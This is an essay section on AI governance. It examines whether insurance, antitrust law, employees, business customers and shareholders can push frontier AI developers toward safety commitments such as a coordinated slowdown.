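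Three Mile Island changed the nuclear industry even though nobody died there at the time, so a frightening near miss could have a similar effect on AI. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest candidate. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. The White House accord followed within about ten weeks, but its signatories didn't agree to inspect one another.

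Legal backing for the pledges is growing. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework lists laws in California and New York, Illinois's SB 315, and pre-release testing with a federal center as existing measures to build on. None of these gives a US regulator a power comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's authority to close a plant.

#### Could insurers enforce a pledge?

Trout thinks they could, but only if governments made developers buy insurance against catastrophes. Ordinary business policies probably cover most small AI accidents, but they almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and proposes a mutual insurer like NEIL, through which a few developers would insure and monitor one another. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although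 the company didn't fund the research.

Evidence from pollution insurance gives the idea some support. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance against routine pollution had little benefit or made firms more careless, while insurance against disasters such as oil spills seemed to make them more careful. One explanation is that insurers monitor a client more closely when it could cost them a very large sum.

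However, a lower premium probably wouldn't change a developer's behavior. Suppose a company has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage. A fair premium would be $20 million a year, and halving the risk would save the company $10 million a year. But if the necessary safety work delayed a model that earns $1 billion a month, a one-week delay would cost about $230 million. The insurer would have much more influence if the company couldn't legally operate without cover.

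The nuclear industry's history also suggests that insurance isn't enough. Its operators had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and from 1975 the law made them share the cost of a very large accident at any of their plants. They still didn't set up serious peer inspection until after Three Mile Island. Insurers can also protect themselves without making anyone safer, for example by helping a client avoid blame in court.

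#### Does competition law allow developers to cooperate?

US antitrust law limits the agreements competitors can make. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that fear of an antitrust case may discourage developers from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even when doing so would clearly help.

The antitrust risk depends on what AI developers agree to do. Courts usually weigh the benefits of shared standards or safety data against any harm to competition. A joint promise to stop releasing models looks more like a cartel restricting supply, which courts treat much more harshly. A safety motive may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe structures.

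After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in AI development, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. An article in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, describes proposed safe harbors, rules that would protect responsible cooperation on safety.

In the meantime, each developer can adopt its own policy, and developers can lobby together for a law that requires a pause. An outside evaluator can also examine several rivals without passing their secrets between them, as METR did with four developers in early 2026. Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to a joint pause, but it does much less to justify withholding reports of safety incidents.

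### Who puts pressure on AI developers?

Neighbors of a polluting factory can smell the fumes, complain to officials and sue. Most people who might be harmed by a dangerous AI model can't see the danger, so much of the pressure on AI developers has to come from their employees, customers and owners.

#### Staff

An AI developer's employees know far more about its models than a factory's neighbors know about its chemicals. In July 2026, staff at the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Fortune reported more than 1,200 signatures, and Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324.

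The letter shows wide support inside the companies, but it put little pressure on them. The signatories asked the government to help make a slowdown possible and didn't ask any employer to slow down. Some of them were company leaders, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Five months earlier, Google and OpenAI employees had made a more direct demand of their employers in the letter "We Will Not Be Divided". Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the letter urged Google and OpenAI to refuse too. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly 1,000. TechRadar added that both companies were reportedly still negotiating over the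 arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

Staff at AI developers have more power than staff in other industries when they threaten to leave, partly because California doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to quit, and he returned within days. But the employees used that power to overrule the board that was supposed to supervise the company. Many employees also own shares, which gives them a financial reason to want fast growth.

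In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). California's SB 53 has since protected some employees who report catastrophic risks.

#### Business customers

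Businesses can demand more than ordinary consumers can, since they sign large contracts and can ask for audits. But Trout doubts that businesses can judge the risks of a system they use throughout their operations, because models are complex, change quickly and are trained on data that customers can't inspect. A few insurers now cover faulty AI products, which gives customers some outside evidence of quality.

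That evidence mostly concerns failures that would hurt the customer. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't invent account balances, but it has little reason to pay more for one that won't help a stranger make a bioweapon. Ford could make suppliers adopt an environmental standard, but no large AI customer is known to have made a comparable demand about catastrophic risk.

Customers can also push for weaker safeguards. After Anthropic refused the military's terms, the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk", which could also cost it business with military contractors. If a company sells mainly to governments and businesses, its most powerful customer may ask it to drop a commitment.

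#### Shareholders

Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Google's parent company have long had public shareholders, and Anthropic went public in November 2026. Large investment funds own shares in most of these companies and in thousands of others. A disaster that damaged the whole economy would hurt such a fund more than one developer's lead would help it, so in theory these funds should want every developer to be careful.

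In practice, investors may not have the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders control a majority at its parent company. Fund managers also face pressure to beat one another every quarter, and a catastrophe that may never happen doesn't affect quarterly results.

Shareholders of a listed company can also sue for securities fraud if it misleads them about its safety work, which gives the company another reason to keep its public promises accurate. Directors can face claims too, but in Boeing's case these came only after the 737 MAX crashes. Shareholders accused the board of failing to oversee safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case in 2021.
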